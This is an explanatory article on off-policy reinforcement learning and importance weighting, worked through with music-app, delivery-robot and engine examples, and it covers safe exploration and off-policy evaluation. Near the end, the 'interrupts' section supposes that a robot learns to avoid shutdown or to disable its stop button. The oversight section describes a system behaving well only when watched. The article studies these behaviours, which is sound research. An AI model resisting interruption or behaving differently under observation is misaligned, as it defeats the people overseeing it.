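# Off-policy reinforcement learning with importance weighting: learning from logged data, demonstrations and safer exploration, and its risks

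## What off-policy learning is and what importance weighting does

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. In off-policy reinforcement learning, the program learns about one way of making decisions, called a policy, from data produced by a different policy. The data may be logs from an older system, recordings of people doing the task, or records from a cautious program that engineers used to explore. Importance weighting is a statistical correction for the difference between the two policies. It counts a recorded decision more heavily if the policy being learned about would make it more often than the policy that produced the data, and less heavily if it would make it less often.

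Importance weighting is older than reinforcement learning and can be derived in one line of algebra. The difficulty arises when the new decisions differ greatly from the old ones.

### The basic terms

When a music app chooses the next song for a listener, the information it has at that moment (the songs so far this evening, the hour, the last skip) is the *state*, and the song it plays is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that arrives afterwards, such as how many minutes the listener stays with the song before skipping. A *policy* is a rule that gives every song a probability of being chosen in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one evening's listening.

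The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and later rewards usually count for less. In the notation of Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One reading of the discount suits the app rather well: $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which here means that the listener puts the phone away.

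The *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return if the app plays song $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a given policy for the rest of the evening. It can differ a lot from the immediate reward. A song that the listener skips after a minute has a low reward, but its Q-value is high if it leads to an hour of songs the listener enjoys.

Off-policy learning involves two policies. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) calls the policy that generates the data the *behaviour policy* and the policy being evaluated the *target policy*. In the app, the behaviour policy might be last year's recommender and the target policy its proposed replacement.

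### On-policy, off-policy and offline

An *on-policy* method learns only from what its current policy has just done. With such a method, the app plays some songs, updates its policy, discards the records and plays more. An *off-policy* method can also use records that another policy produced, and Murphy counts human demonstrations among these. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic arrangement, in which each new version of the policy adds its experience to a store called a replay buffer, and the learner trains on the whole store, including records from versions it has since replaced.

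In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset and does not interact with the environment until training is over. The behaviour policy that produced the data may be unknown. Offline learning is therefore a more restricted form of off-policy learning. A music app that keeps playing songs while it learns will find out if it has overrated one of them, but an app trained offline won't find out during training.

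The terminology is inconsistent. "Batch reinforcement learning" often means offline learning, but it can also mean a method that collects fresh data in rounds, so Levine and colleagues dropped the term. The border between on-policy and off-policy is also blurry. Murphy's table of methods lists Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, as on-policy, but Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that it uses one-step importance sampling. Both descriptions are fair because the algorithm collects its own data but makes several updates on each batch, and after the first update the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the batch.

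### Why learn from someone else's data

The most pressing reason to learn off-policy is the danger of experimenting. A learner that experiments for itself makes many of its worst decisions early, when it has learned least. This does no harm in a simulator, but in clinical trials, online teaching and recommendation, the patients, students and users are part of the environment, and Jiang and Xie note that they are hard to simulate accurately. Levine and colleagues write that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a partially trained one is out of the question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds the example of a central bank, which cannot experiment with interest-rate schedules. Records of past treatments and rate decisions already exist, and learning from them moves much of the danger from training to the new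 policy's first use.

Collecting new data can also be expensive. A sales chatbot that learns by practice needs live people to practise on, and Levine and colleagues expect this to be prohibitively expensive at the scale training requires. A company with human sales staff can instead record the conversations they are already having. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sample-starved" regime, in which the environment is far more complex than the available data can capture. In that regime, discarding every record after one update wastes data that is already scarce.

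Old data can also serve new purposes. Levine and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a kitchen robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. They hope such a robot could learn to make an onion and carrot soup from the stored records alone. Precup and colleagues make the more modest point that an agent can follow only one policy at a time but can learn about many from the same stream of experience.

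Off-policy learning lets engineers separate the policy that gathers the data from the policy they eventually want. A cautious policy can run in the world, occasionally trying an alternative, while the learner uses its records to evaluate a bolder one. Ordinary Q-learning already does something similar. It learns the Q-function of the best policy it can find, using experience gathered by a slightly randomised policy to learn about the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

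### The importance sampling identity

Strip the app down to one state and one decision. Write $b(a)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy plays song $a$, $\pi(a)$ for the probability that the target policy plays it, and $r(a)$ for its average reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)=\sum_a b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,r(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\,r(a)\right].$$

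The middle step only multiplies and divides by $b(a)$. This turns the left side, an average over songs that the new policy would play, which nobody has observed, into the right side, an average over songs that the old policy did play, which are in the log. The fraction $\pi(a)/b(a)$ is the *importance ratio*. With a single decision, it is also the *importance weight*, the factor that scales a record's contribution to the average. Over a longer trajectory, the weight is the product of the ratios for each action.

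The identity lets us estimate the value by multiplying each logged reward by its weight and taking the ordinary average. Precup and colleagues recall the classical results that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs of the same size, and consistent, meaning that it converges to the right value as one log grows.

Importance weighting assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy might take. Jiang and Xie state this *support condition* as $b(a \mid s) > 0$ for every state $s$ and action $a$ with $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$. Precup and colleagues require the behaviour policy to be "soft", with a non-zero probability for every action in every state. This is stronger than necessary for the identity to hold for one given target policy, but it is useful in practice because a soft behaviour policy supports any target policy, including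 one devised later.

### Ten records from the music app

Suppose the app has only two songs. The old policy plays song A 80% of the time and song B 20%. The new policy would do the reverse. Listeners stay one minute with A and two minutes with B, so the new policy's true value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 minutes. The log holds ten records, eight of A and two of B.

| Song | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Records | Reward | Weighted total |
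|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 8 × 0.25 × 1 = 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |

The weighted rewards total 18, and dividing by the ten records gives an estimate of 1.8 for the new policy's value. The unweighted average is 1.2, which is the old policy's value.

The example works out neatly because the log contains exactly two plays of B, but a real log of ten records might contain none, or four. Each play of B in place of A raises the estimate by 0.775, so a log with no B gives 0.25, a log with one gives about 1.03, and a log with three gives about 2.58. The true value can't be 2.58, since no song earns more than 2, yet roughly a third of all ten-record logs contain three or more plays of B. The estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. The variance of one weighted record from the old policy is about sixty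 times that of one record from the new policy, so it takes about sixty times as many old records to reach the same precision.

If the old policy always plays A, the support condition fails. The weight on A becomes 0.2, and more data of the same kind cannot correct the estimate, which stays at 0.2. The average weight is a clue to the problem. It tends to 1 when the support condition holds, but here it stays at 0.2 because the log has no examples of the other 0.8 of the new policy's behaviour.

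The condition is also weak, and can hold even when the estimate is useless for deciding whether to switch policies. For example, if the old policy plays B once in a thousand times, the condition holds and the weight on B is 800. A log of 300 records then has about a three in four chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is again about 0.2. If the log contains one B, the estimate is about 5.5.

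Importance weights are useful in problems with far too many states to tabulate, because they require only the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions, not an estimate of what each action is worth in each state. With two songs and one state, it is also sensible to average the rewards for each song separately and combine the two averages in the new policy's proportions. Jiang and Xie use a similar toy problem to show importance sampling at its least efficient, with an error that can grow exponentially in the number of steps even though the problem is easy.

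### From radiation shields to reinforcement learning

Importance sampling comes from Monte Carlo statistics, which estimates quantities by random simulation. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the idea in two papers of June 1949, one by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and one by Gerald Goertzel. Both men belonged to a group studying how neutron and gamma radiation weakens as it passes through thick shields. The method simulates more neutrons in the regions that most affect the answer, then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Kahn and Goertzel first called it "quota sampling", a name statisticians already used for something else. The term "importance sampling" appeared in print in 1950.

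In the shield calculations, researchers chose a convenient sampling distribution to get a less noisy answer. John Hammersley and David Handscomb's 1964 treatment still stressed this reduction in variance, according to *Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation. Off-policy learning uses the same identity, but somebody else chose the sampling distribution, usually for reasons unrelated to the new policy. The weights then tend to add noise, as they do in the music app.

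Precup and colleagues applied the technique systematically to off-policy evaluation, though they credit a 1998 textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto with an earlier weighted method. In one of their tests, which reversed the policies in the music app example, the target policy took the first of two actions 80% of the time and the behaviour policy took it 20% of the time. They ran up to 1,000 episodes on each of 100 randomly built problems with 100 states each. Plain importance sampling was generally slow and had high variance. Tree backup did best in the medium and long run. It does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities. At each step it averages over the actions that the target policy might take, using its current value estimates for those the behaviour policy did not choose. The result is good evidence that importance weighting is not always the best method. It is weak evidence about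 logs that lack some actions, because the behaviour policies tried both actions regularly and the problems were small, with a separate table entry for every state and action.

### Two ways of handling the mismatch

One response to the mismatch is to reweight the data so that, on average, they look as if the target policy had produced them. This requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which Precup and colleagues warned may be unknown for complex agents. For example, a human demonstrator who turns left does not record how likely she was to do so.

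The alternative, which usually starts from a Q-function, is to *keep the learner from relying on what the data do not show*. Because the action is an input to $Q(s,a)$, a record of playing song B is evidence about song B no matter how rarely the old policy played it, so one-step learning needs no importance ratio. For this reason, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for learning from a replay buffer, works without importance ratios.

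Value estimates are unreliable for songs that are not in the log. A neural network still assigns them values, and a learner that looks for the highest value will tend to choose songs the network has overrated. If the app is still playing songs, new data soon reveal the error, but a fixed log never does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that treating a fixed dataset as a replay buffer fails "catastrophically" in practice, because the errors feed into further value estimates and compound. Offline methods therefore restrain the learner, for example by limiting how far the new policy can depart from the behaviour policy or, like Conservative Q-Learning, by lowering the estimated values of actions that the data do not support.

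A learner that only copied the log would face no mismatch, but as Levine and colleagues observe, a policy must at some point act differently from the log to do better than it. In the music app, a learner that stays close to the log may keep playing mostly A even though B earns twice as much. A learner that uses reweighting may need sixty times as much data as a direct trial to be equally sure of B's advantage.

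## Collecting usable data, with a safer policy where exploration is dangerous

Every off-policy method depends on the data logged while the behaviour policy was running. Engineers can change the estimator afterwards, but if the log omits the inputs the old system acted on, or the probabilities it gave to the available actions, they usually can't recover them.

### What a log must hold

A usable log records, for each decision, the state given to the behaviour policy, the action taken, the probability the policy assigned to that action at the time, and the outcome.

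The state is easy to get wrong. If the music app keeps one profile per listener and overwrites it every night, an analyst who matches Monday's songs with Friday's profiles will compute the target policy's probabilities for states in which the app never chose a song. The logged action should be the one that took effect. If the policy picks song B but a licensing filter replaces it with song A, the listener's reaction is evidence about A, so the log should record the probability that the policy and the filter together would play A.

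Storing the probability with each decision is much simpler than recomputing it later, which requires running the exact version of the policy that made the decision on the stored state. An app that retrains every hour goes through more than 8,000 versions a year. Keeping the behaviour policy fixed during collection also helps. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) points out that adaptive algorithms send less and less traffic to actions that did badly early on. The log then holds little evidence about those actions, and simple averages over it can be badly biased.

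The data should record harm separately from reward. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) do this by recording a cost at each step to mark unsafe events. If engineers merge cost and reward into a single score, nobody can later look for the policy with the best reward among those that cause few accidents.

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

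Human operators don't report the probabilities of their actions, so the usual approach is to train a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and use its predicted probabilities as the denominators of the importance ratios. With few states, these probabilities can be estimated by counting how often operators took each action in each state. If they opened a valve on 30 of 100 recorded visits to a state, the estimated probability of opening it in that state is 0.3.

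One would expect fitted probabilities to be a poor substitute for the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that they often give *more* accurate estimates, even where researchers have the true ones to hand. The music app shows how this can happen. When a ten-record log happens to contain three plays of B instead of two, the true probabilities give the impossible estimate of 2.58 minutes. Counting gives fitted probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the estimate becomes

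$$\frac{1}{10}\left(7\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.7}\cdot 1+3\cdot\frac{0.8}{0.3}\cdot 2\right)=1.8,$$

which is exactly right. The log has too many plays of B, so the fitted probability of B is too high, and the larger denominator cancels the excess. The same cancellation happens in every log that contains at least one play of each song. Over all possible ten-record logs, the root-mean-square error is 0.98 minutes with the true probabilities and 0.52 with the fitted ones.

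Almost all the remaining error comes from the logs with no B, about 11% of the total, for which the fitted estimate is 0.2. These logs lower the average estimate to 1.63, so the fitted method is biased. Hanna and colleagues prove that the method is biased in general. They also prove that it is consistent if the family of models includes the true behaviour policy, and that with enough data its variance is no higher than with the true probabilities. In a small sample, the variance may be higher. The benefit also depends on fitting the model to the same records that it will reweight, because a model fitted to other data does not reflect the sampling error in these records and so cannot cancel it.

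When trajectories have several steps, a model that predicts each action from the whole history can give better estimates than one that uses only the current state, even if the behaviour policy itself used only the current state. A finite log contains chance patterns that such a policy would not produce on average, and the longer-memory model corrects for those as well. If the environment is deterministic and every possible trajectory appears in the log at least once, the estimate has no error. This condition is hard to meet because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and in small samples a shorter memory worked better. No fitted behaviour policy corrects for chance variation in the rewards or in the environment's response.

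Errors in the fitted model compound because the ratios multiply. If the model overstates the probability of every recorded action by 10%, a 20-step trajectory gets only about 15% of the weight it should have. If each state appears only once in the log, a model that is too flexible can assign probability 1 to whatever the operator did there, and the weights then carry no information about the behaviour policy. Hanna and colleagues suggest choosing the model on held-out data, though their results with continuous actions suggest that the best predictor of held-out actions may not give the best value estimate. If the operator acted on something the log omits, such as a patient's expression, no model of the recorded states will recover the right probabilities.

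### What caution costs

So far the behaviour policy has been whatever it happened to be. Where experiments can hurt somebody, engineers may deliberately choose a cautious one.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a road or use a footbridge. The cautious policy crosses the road 1% of the time, while the target policy would cross it 50% of the time. In 1,000 decisions under the cautious policy, the robot makes about ten crossings, each with a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and about 990 bridge trips, each with a weight of about 0.5. The crossings therefore carry about half of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, is only about 40.

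Now suppose that one crossing in twenty ends in a collision. Per 1,000 decisions, the target policy would cause 25 collisions on average and the cautious policy 0.5, which is the reason for using the cautious one. But there is a 60% chance that its ten crossings all pass without a collision, which would make the estimated rate for the target policy zero. If one collision occurs, its weight of 50 makes the estimate 50 per 1,000, twice the true rate. Each further collision adds another 50, so no log of this kind can give an estimate near 25.

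If the cautious policy never crosses, the log contains no crossings and no collisions, so the estimated collision rate is zero however long the robot runs. This failure of support makes a dangerous policy look safe, whereas in the music app it made the new policy look worse than it was. The average weight settles at 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that half of the new policy's behavior is missing from the log, but not how bad that half is.

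In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on AI accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that an importance-weighted estimate has very large or even infinite variance unless the old and new distributions are close. A cautious policy is useful for exploration only to the extent that it takes some of the risk it is meant to avoid, so several research groups have studied how to allocate a limited amount of risk.

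### Designing the policy that gathers the data

Engineers in industry commonly mix the current production policy with uniformly random choices. If the logging policy must earn at least 80% of the production policy's reward, they follow the production policy 80% of the time and choose uniformly at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton show that this is safe by their definition but generally wasteful.

They assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that nothing else is known about them. To guarantee 80% of the production policy's reward, the logging policy must then take every action at least 80% as often as the production policy does, because any action might be the only good one. Within that limit, they maximize the smallest action probability, because its inverse is the largest importance weight that any target policy could need.

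In their example, the production policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their water-filling method keeps 80% of each probability (0.08, 0.24 and 0.48) and adds the remaining 0.2 to the lowest. This raises the first action to 0.24, level with the second, and then raises both to 0.26.

| Logging policy | Rare action | Middle action | Common action | Largest possible weight | Records for the same error bound |
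|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production policy alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 80% production, 20% uniform | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.547 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Most uniform mixture the limit allows | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.8 | 1 |

The last column follows from their error bound, which is proportional to the largest possible weight divided by the square root of the number of records. The usual 80/20 mixture needs about three times as many records as water-filling for the same error guarantee.

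Earlier data can allow the logging policy to explore more. In a two-action example, the production policy takes one action 80% of the time, and the logging policy must earn at least 90% of the production policy's reward. If past data indicate that the favoured action is better, the best safe design takes it 67% of the time. If they indicate that it is worse, an even split is safe because taking the other action more often raises the reward. Zhu and Kveton ran simulations with 100 actions, some of them built from images of handwritten digits. The mixture always met the safety limit but gave the least informative data. A design that ignored safety gave the most informative data but often broke the limit. Their design met the limit and, on the digits, came close to the unsafe design in accuracy.

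"Safe" here means only that the average reward does not fall too far. Water-filling takes the action that the production policy avoids most and raises its probability from 10% to 26%. If the production policy avoids that action because it is dangerous, this change makes harm more likely. The guarantee depends on no action being able to reduce the reward by more than one unit. That assumption is reasonable for choosing web pages or songs, but not for controlling a robot near a road.

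Maximising the smallest probability makes sense if engineers don't yet know which policy they will want to evaluate. If they do know, they can manage with less data. In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (SEPEC), Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) design the logging policy to compare a given target policy with a safe baseline. In their toy example, the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both policies take the third action equally often, so its reward doesn't affect which policy is better. Without a safety limit, the best logging policy never takes that action and takes the other two equally often.

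With a limit of 80% of the baseline's reward, their rule gives probabilities of 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40. A mixture of 80% baseline and 20% target gives 0.34, 0.16 and 0.50, and needs about 37% more data by their measure of variance. In simulations with ten actions and 500 decisions, SEPEC had lower error than both the mixture and Zhu and Kveton's design, and detected a real improvement more often, with negligible loss from breaking the limit. An ordinary A/B test, which gives half the traffic to each policy, was slightly more accurate when the limit was very strict, but it broke the limit. The comparison doesn't measure one drawback, which is that data designed to answer one question efficiently may include few examples of the actions that matter for the next.

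In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) study multi-step decisions and let the behaviour policy change between episodes. Their algorithm keeps a running safety budget. While the budget is positive, the algorithm first explores more generally, then chooses the actions that would most reduce the error of the value estimate. When the budget falls below zero, it returns to a trusted baseline policy until the budget has recovered enough to continue exploring. In their simulations, this gave accurate estimates within the safety limit.

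Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that in some cases no algorithm can both respect the safety limit and close the gap to the ideal unconstrained design at the rate they were aiming for, even if it knows in advance how noisy each action is. One such case has a single state and three actions. The baseline action has a safety score of 0.5, another action scores slightly higher, and the third scores 0 and has very noisy rewards. Evaluating a policy that uses the third action requires trying that action many times. With a tolerance of 10%, the average safety score must stay at or above 0.45, so each trial of the unsafe action must be offset by nine rounds of the baseline. The proof that their own algorithm works well assumes that such cases don't arise, but they look a lot like the cases in which one would most want a safe way to explore.

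### Guides and safe sets

These designs are for evaluating policies or choosing among simple actions. To train a new policy for a complicated task, Yang and colleagues use two policies, a guide and a student. The guide trains in a simulator, where accidents are harmless. It receives no task reward and learns to explore widely while limiting unsafe behavior. In the real task, the guide supervises data collection while the student learns.

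In the more successful version, the student starts each trajectory and the guide takes over from the first unsafe event until the end. The method builds on Soft Actor-Critic, which does not normally need importance ratios, but the researchers warn that the value estimates may diverge when most of the data come from a guide that behaves very differently from the student. They therefore store with each record the student's probability of the action divided by the probability under whichever policy was acting, clip this ratio above and below to limit the variance, and multiply the training loss by it. The student also gets a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to take, and the bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

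They tested this on three simulated navigation tasks with hazards, varying who gathered the data. When only the student acted, it learned a safe policy but broke the safety limit early in training. When only the guide acted, data collection was safe, but the student did not learn a safe, high-performing policy. The switch between them kept data collection within the limit throughout, and the student learned the task. A gradual handover from guide to student was less successful and did not stay safe in the two harder tasks.

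The failure with guide-only data matters because having the safe policy collect everything is the obvious first approach. It likely failed because the guide rarely visits the situations that the student's own mistakes would lead to. The successful approach still permits some unsafe events, since its limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode and the guide steps in only after the first unsafe event. The guide's safety in training is evidence of its safety in the world only if the simulator represents the real dangers correctly.

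*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) is stricter and requires that training never visit unsafe states. It begins with a randomised behaviour policy that, by assumption, stays inside a safe set of states. This policy need not be good at the task, and might be a conventional controller with added noise or a model fitted to records that contain no unsafe states.

The difficulty is then the one from the footbridge. The log contains no evidence of danger, so ordinary Q-learning may overrate whatever lies just outside the safe set. Their remedy changes the target towards which the Q-function moves at each update. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value available in the next state $s'$. Their version uses

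$$r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_a \tilde b(a\mid s')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $\tilde b$ is the behaviour policy with a little uniform noise mixed in and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the learner must stay close to it. This is a softened maximum in which an action counts for little if the behaviour policy hardly ever takes it. Suppose a familiar action has probability 0.99 and value 1, and an almost untried one has probability 0.01 and an inflated value of 2. Ordinary Q-learning would use 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula gives 1.03, and the resulting policy takes the untried action 7% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives 1.54 and the policy takes the untried action more than 99% of the time. The protection depends on choosing $\lambda$ well, and on how inflated the bad estimates are.

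Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems. On a 16-square frozen lake with holes in it, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. Its values for unsafe moves stayed at zero because it never tried them. On the second problem, balancing a pole on a cart, it reached the best possible performance with discrete actions, while most rival methods failed or were unstable. It also kept the pole closer to upright than rivals with similar returns. But when the researchers fitted the behaviour policy to a dataset and allowed continuous actions, the method performed poorly and its value estimates were no longer accurate. They attribute this to the imperfect fit. Some rivals did better there by extrapolating beyond the data, which the method is designed to prevent.

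The results are encouraging for problems where engineers already have a controller they trust, but they are not evidence that the method can find the boundary of the safe set. The behaviour policy keeps training safe, and the researchers acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data may still leave the safe set when it runs.

Amodei and colleagues listed six routes to safer exploration in 2016, and most of these designs combine two or three of them. Yang and colleagues' guide explores in simulation and then acts as a trusted policy that can take over. Safe-Support Q-Learning uses bounded exploration, in which the agent moves freely inside a region that engineers believe to be safe. Amodei and colleagues proposed stricter versions of both ideas. Even the worst action inside the bounded region should be recoverable, and the trusted policy should check that an action is recoverable before the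 agent takes it. For example, a robot helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can still pull it out. Another route was to replace average reward with a criterion that gives extra weight to rare disasters, but Zhu and Kveton, SEPEC and SaVeR all use averages. A fifth was to use human demonstrations, which can reduce the need to explore at all. The last was to have people check risky actions, although Amodei and colleagues worried that there might be too many actions, or too little time to judge them.

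### When a person interrupts

When a person stops a robot, they change the data it learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether the robot will learn to avoid being stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. Suppose the reward is 1 for fetching a box, 0.6 for sorting and 0 for an interrupted trip. Trips outside then average 0.5, so a robot that learns from its average experience will stay indoors. By the same logic, a robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do so.

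Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a change of behaviour policy, not as part of the task. With some probability, the person's choice of action replaces the robot's. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, updates its estimate towards the value of the action that comes next. Half the time that action is the forced return, so a robot using Sarsa learns a value of 0.5 for going outside and chooses sorting instead. Q-learning updates towards the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot got to take it, so the learned value of going outside is 1 with or without interruptions.

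Importance weighting gives the same answer as Q-learning. If the target policy always fetches the box, while the robot and person together fetch it half the time, each completed trip has a weight of 2 and each forced return a weight of 0, so the weights average 1. The denominator has to be the probability that the robot and person together produce the action, for the same reason as with the licensing filter.

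The proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner keeps a separate value for every state and action and goes on trying all of them indefinitely. Interruptions may become more frequent, but only slowly enough that uninterrupted attempts never run out. A neural network trained for a limited time does not exactly meet any of these conditions. Sarsa can have the same property if it is changed slightly to update towards the value of the action that the robot *would* have chosen without the interruption.

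Because of this indifference, the robot also learns nothing from being stopped. It still values going outside as highly as before, so the person has to keep watching the weather. If the person always steps in before the damage occurs, the log contains no examples of damage, and the learner has the same problem as the robot that never crossed the road.

### Choosing at random what people judge

People can also review decisions afterwards, but the way cases are selected for review can introduce another mismatch. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day and people have time to judge 100. If they pick the suspicious ones, or the assistant chooses when to ask, the judged cases differ from the rest. To estimate the average over all decisions fairly, each judged case must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a case with a 20% chance counts 5 times and one with a 0.5%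 chance counts 200 times. This requires knowing those chances.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed "counterfactual oversight", in which the system makes each decision before a random draw determines whether people will judge it. Every decision has the same 1% chance of being judged, so the judged decisions are a fair sample of what the policy does, and their plain average needs no weights. Because the draw comes after the decision, the system cannot behave well only when someone is going to look. Amodei and colleagues suggested a simple, related experiment in which a learner gets its reward on a random 10% of episodes, to see whether it learns nearly as fast as with reward on all of them. They thought success quite likely on basic control tasks.

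Random selection often misses rare failures. A mistake that happens once in those 10,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being among the 100 that people judge, which is a good reason to also search for suspicious cases and accept the importance weights this requires. The random sample is also representative only of the policy that made the decisions, so the day's judgements become off-policy data once the system has learned from them and changed.

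## Estimating a new policy's value from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's average return using only trajectories that the behaviour policy produced. The weighted average from the music app example is enough when each record holds a single decision. If a record holds a sequence of decisions, the estimator multiplies their ratios together, and the products within one log can range from nearly zero to a million.

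### Three ways to weight a trajectory

Let $\rho_t$ be the importance ratio at step $t$, and $\rho_{1:t}$ the product of the first $t$ ratios. *Ordinary importance sampling* multiplies the return $G^{(i)}$ of each trajectory by the product of all $H$ of its ratios, then averages over the $n$ trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\,G^{(i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased if the support condition holds and the log has the right probabilities. *Weighted importance sampling*, also called self-normalised, divides by the total weight instead of by $n$:

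$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\,G^{(i)}}{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}}.$$

Precup and colleagues explain why this is usually steadier. When an unlikely trajectory has a huge weight, that weight appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, which dampens the trajectory's effect. The estimate is somewhat biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. If the log has only one trajectory, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which on average equals the value of the *old* policy.

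*Per-decision importance sampling* starts from the observation that a reward cannot depend on actions taken after it. Each reward therefore needs only the ratios up to its own step:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\,r^{(i)}_t.$$

Precup and colleagues prove that this estimate is also unbiased.

Suppose an evening on the music app now consists of two songs. For each one, the old policy picks song A, worth one minute, or song B, worth two, with equal probability. The new policy picks B 80% of the time, so the ratio is 1.6 for each B and 0.4 for each A. Without discounting, the new policy's true value is 3.6 minutes an evening. The log holds three evenings.

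| Songs | Weight after first song | Weight after both | Return | Ordinary contribution | Per-decision contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 1.6 | 2.56 | 4 | 10.24 | 1.6 × 2 + 2.56 × 2 = 8.32 |
| B, A | 1.6 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 | 1.6 × 2 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.84 |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.64 × 2 = 1.68 |
| Total | | 3.84 | | 14.08 | 13.84 |

The ordinary estimate is 14.08/3 = 4.69 minutes and the per-decision estimate is 13.84/3 = 4.61. Both exceed the maximum possible return of four minutes for two songs. The weighted estimate is 14.08/3.84 = 3.67. It always stays within the range of the logged returns because it is a weighted average of them.

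One log is too little to compare the estimates, but this problem is small enough to work through every possible log of three evenings. Across those logs, the root-mean-square error is 2.25 minutes for the ordinary estimate, 1.71 for the per-decision estimate and 0.53 for the weighted one. The weighted estimate averages 3.37 minutes, so it is biased downwards by 0.23 minutes, but this is small compared with the reduction in error of about three quarters from the ordinary estimate. The per-decision and weighted estimates can also be combined by dividing each step's weighted rewards by that step's total weight, which gives 3.72 minutes for the log in the table.

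### Why long tasks are hard

If the behaviour policy still chooses between two actions by coin toss but the target policy is deterministic, every ratio is either 2 or 0. After $H$ steps, the weight is $2^H$ with probability $2^{-H}$ and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1, as it should be, but its variance is $2^H-1$. At 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a million.

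*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a small example in which a policy either keeps or replaces an engine at each of four periods. The behaviour policy decides at random, while the target policy keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones. Of the twelve trajectories in the log, one agrees with the target policy throughout. Its return is 2.22 and its weight is 16, so the ordinary estimate is 16 × 2.22/12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05. When the task had ten periods, weighted importance sampling was undefined for 21 of 40 simulated logs, because at some period no trajectory still agreed with the target policy and the weights summed to zero.

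A deterministic target is a harsh test, so consider a mild one. The behaviour policy still tosses a coin, and the target policy takes one action with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and nobody looking at a single step would worry about them. The mean squared ratio is

$$\tfrac12(1.2^2+0.8^2)=1.04,$$

and the mean squared weight after 100 steps is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50. By the usual approximation, a log of $n$ trajectories is worth $n$ divided by the mean squared weight, so 1,000 trajectories are worth about 20. The weights are very uneven. On average, about 14% of the trajectories carry 82% of the total weight.

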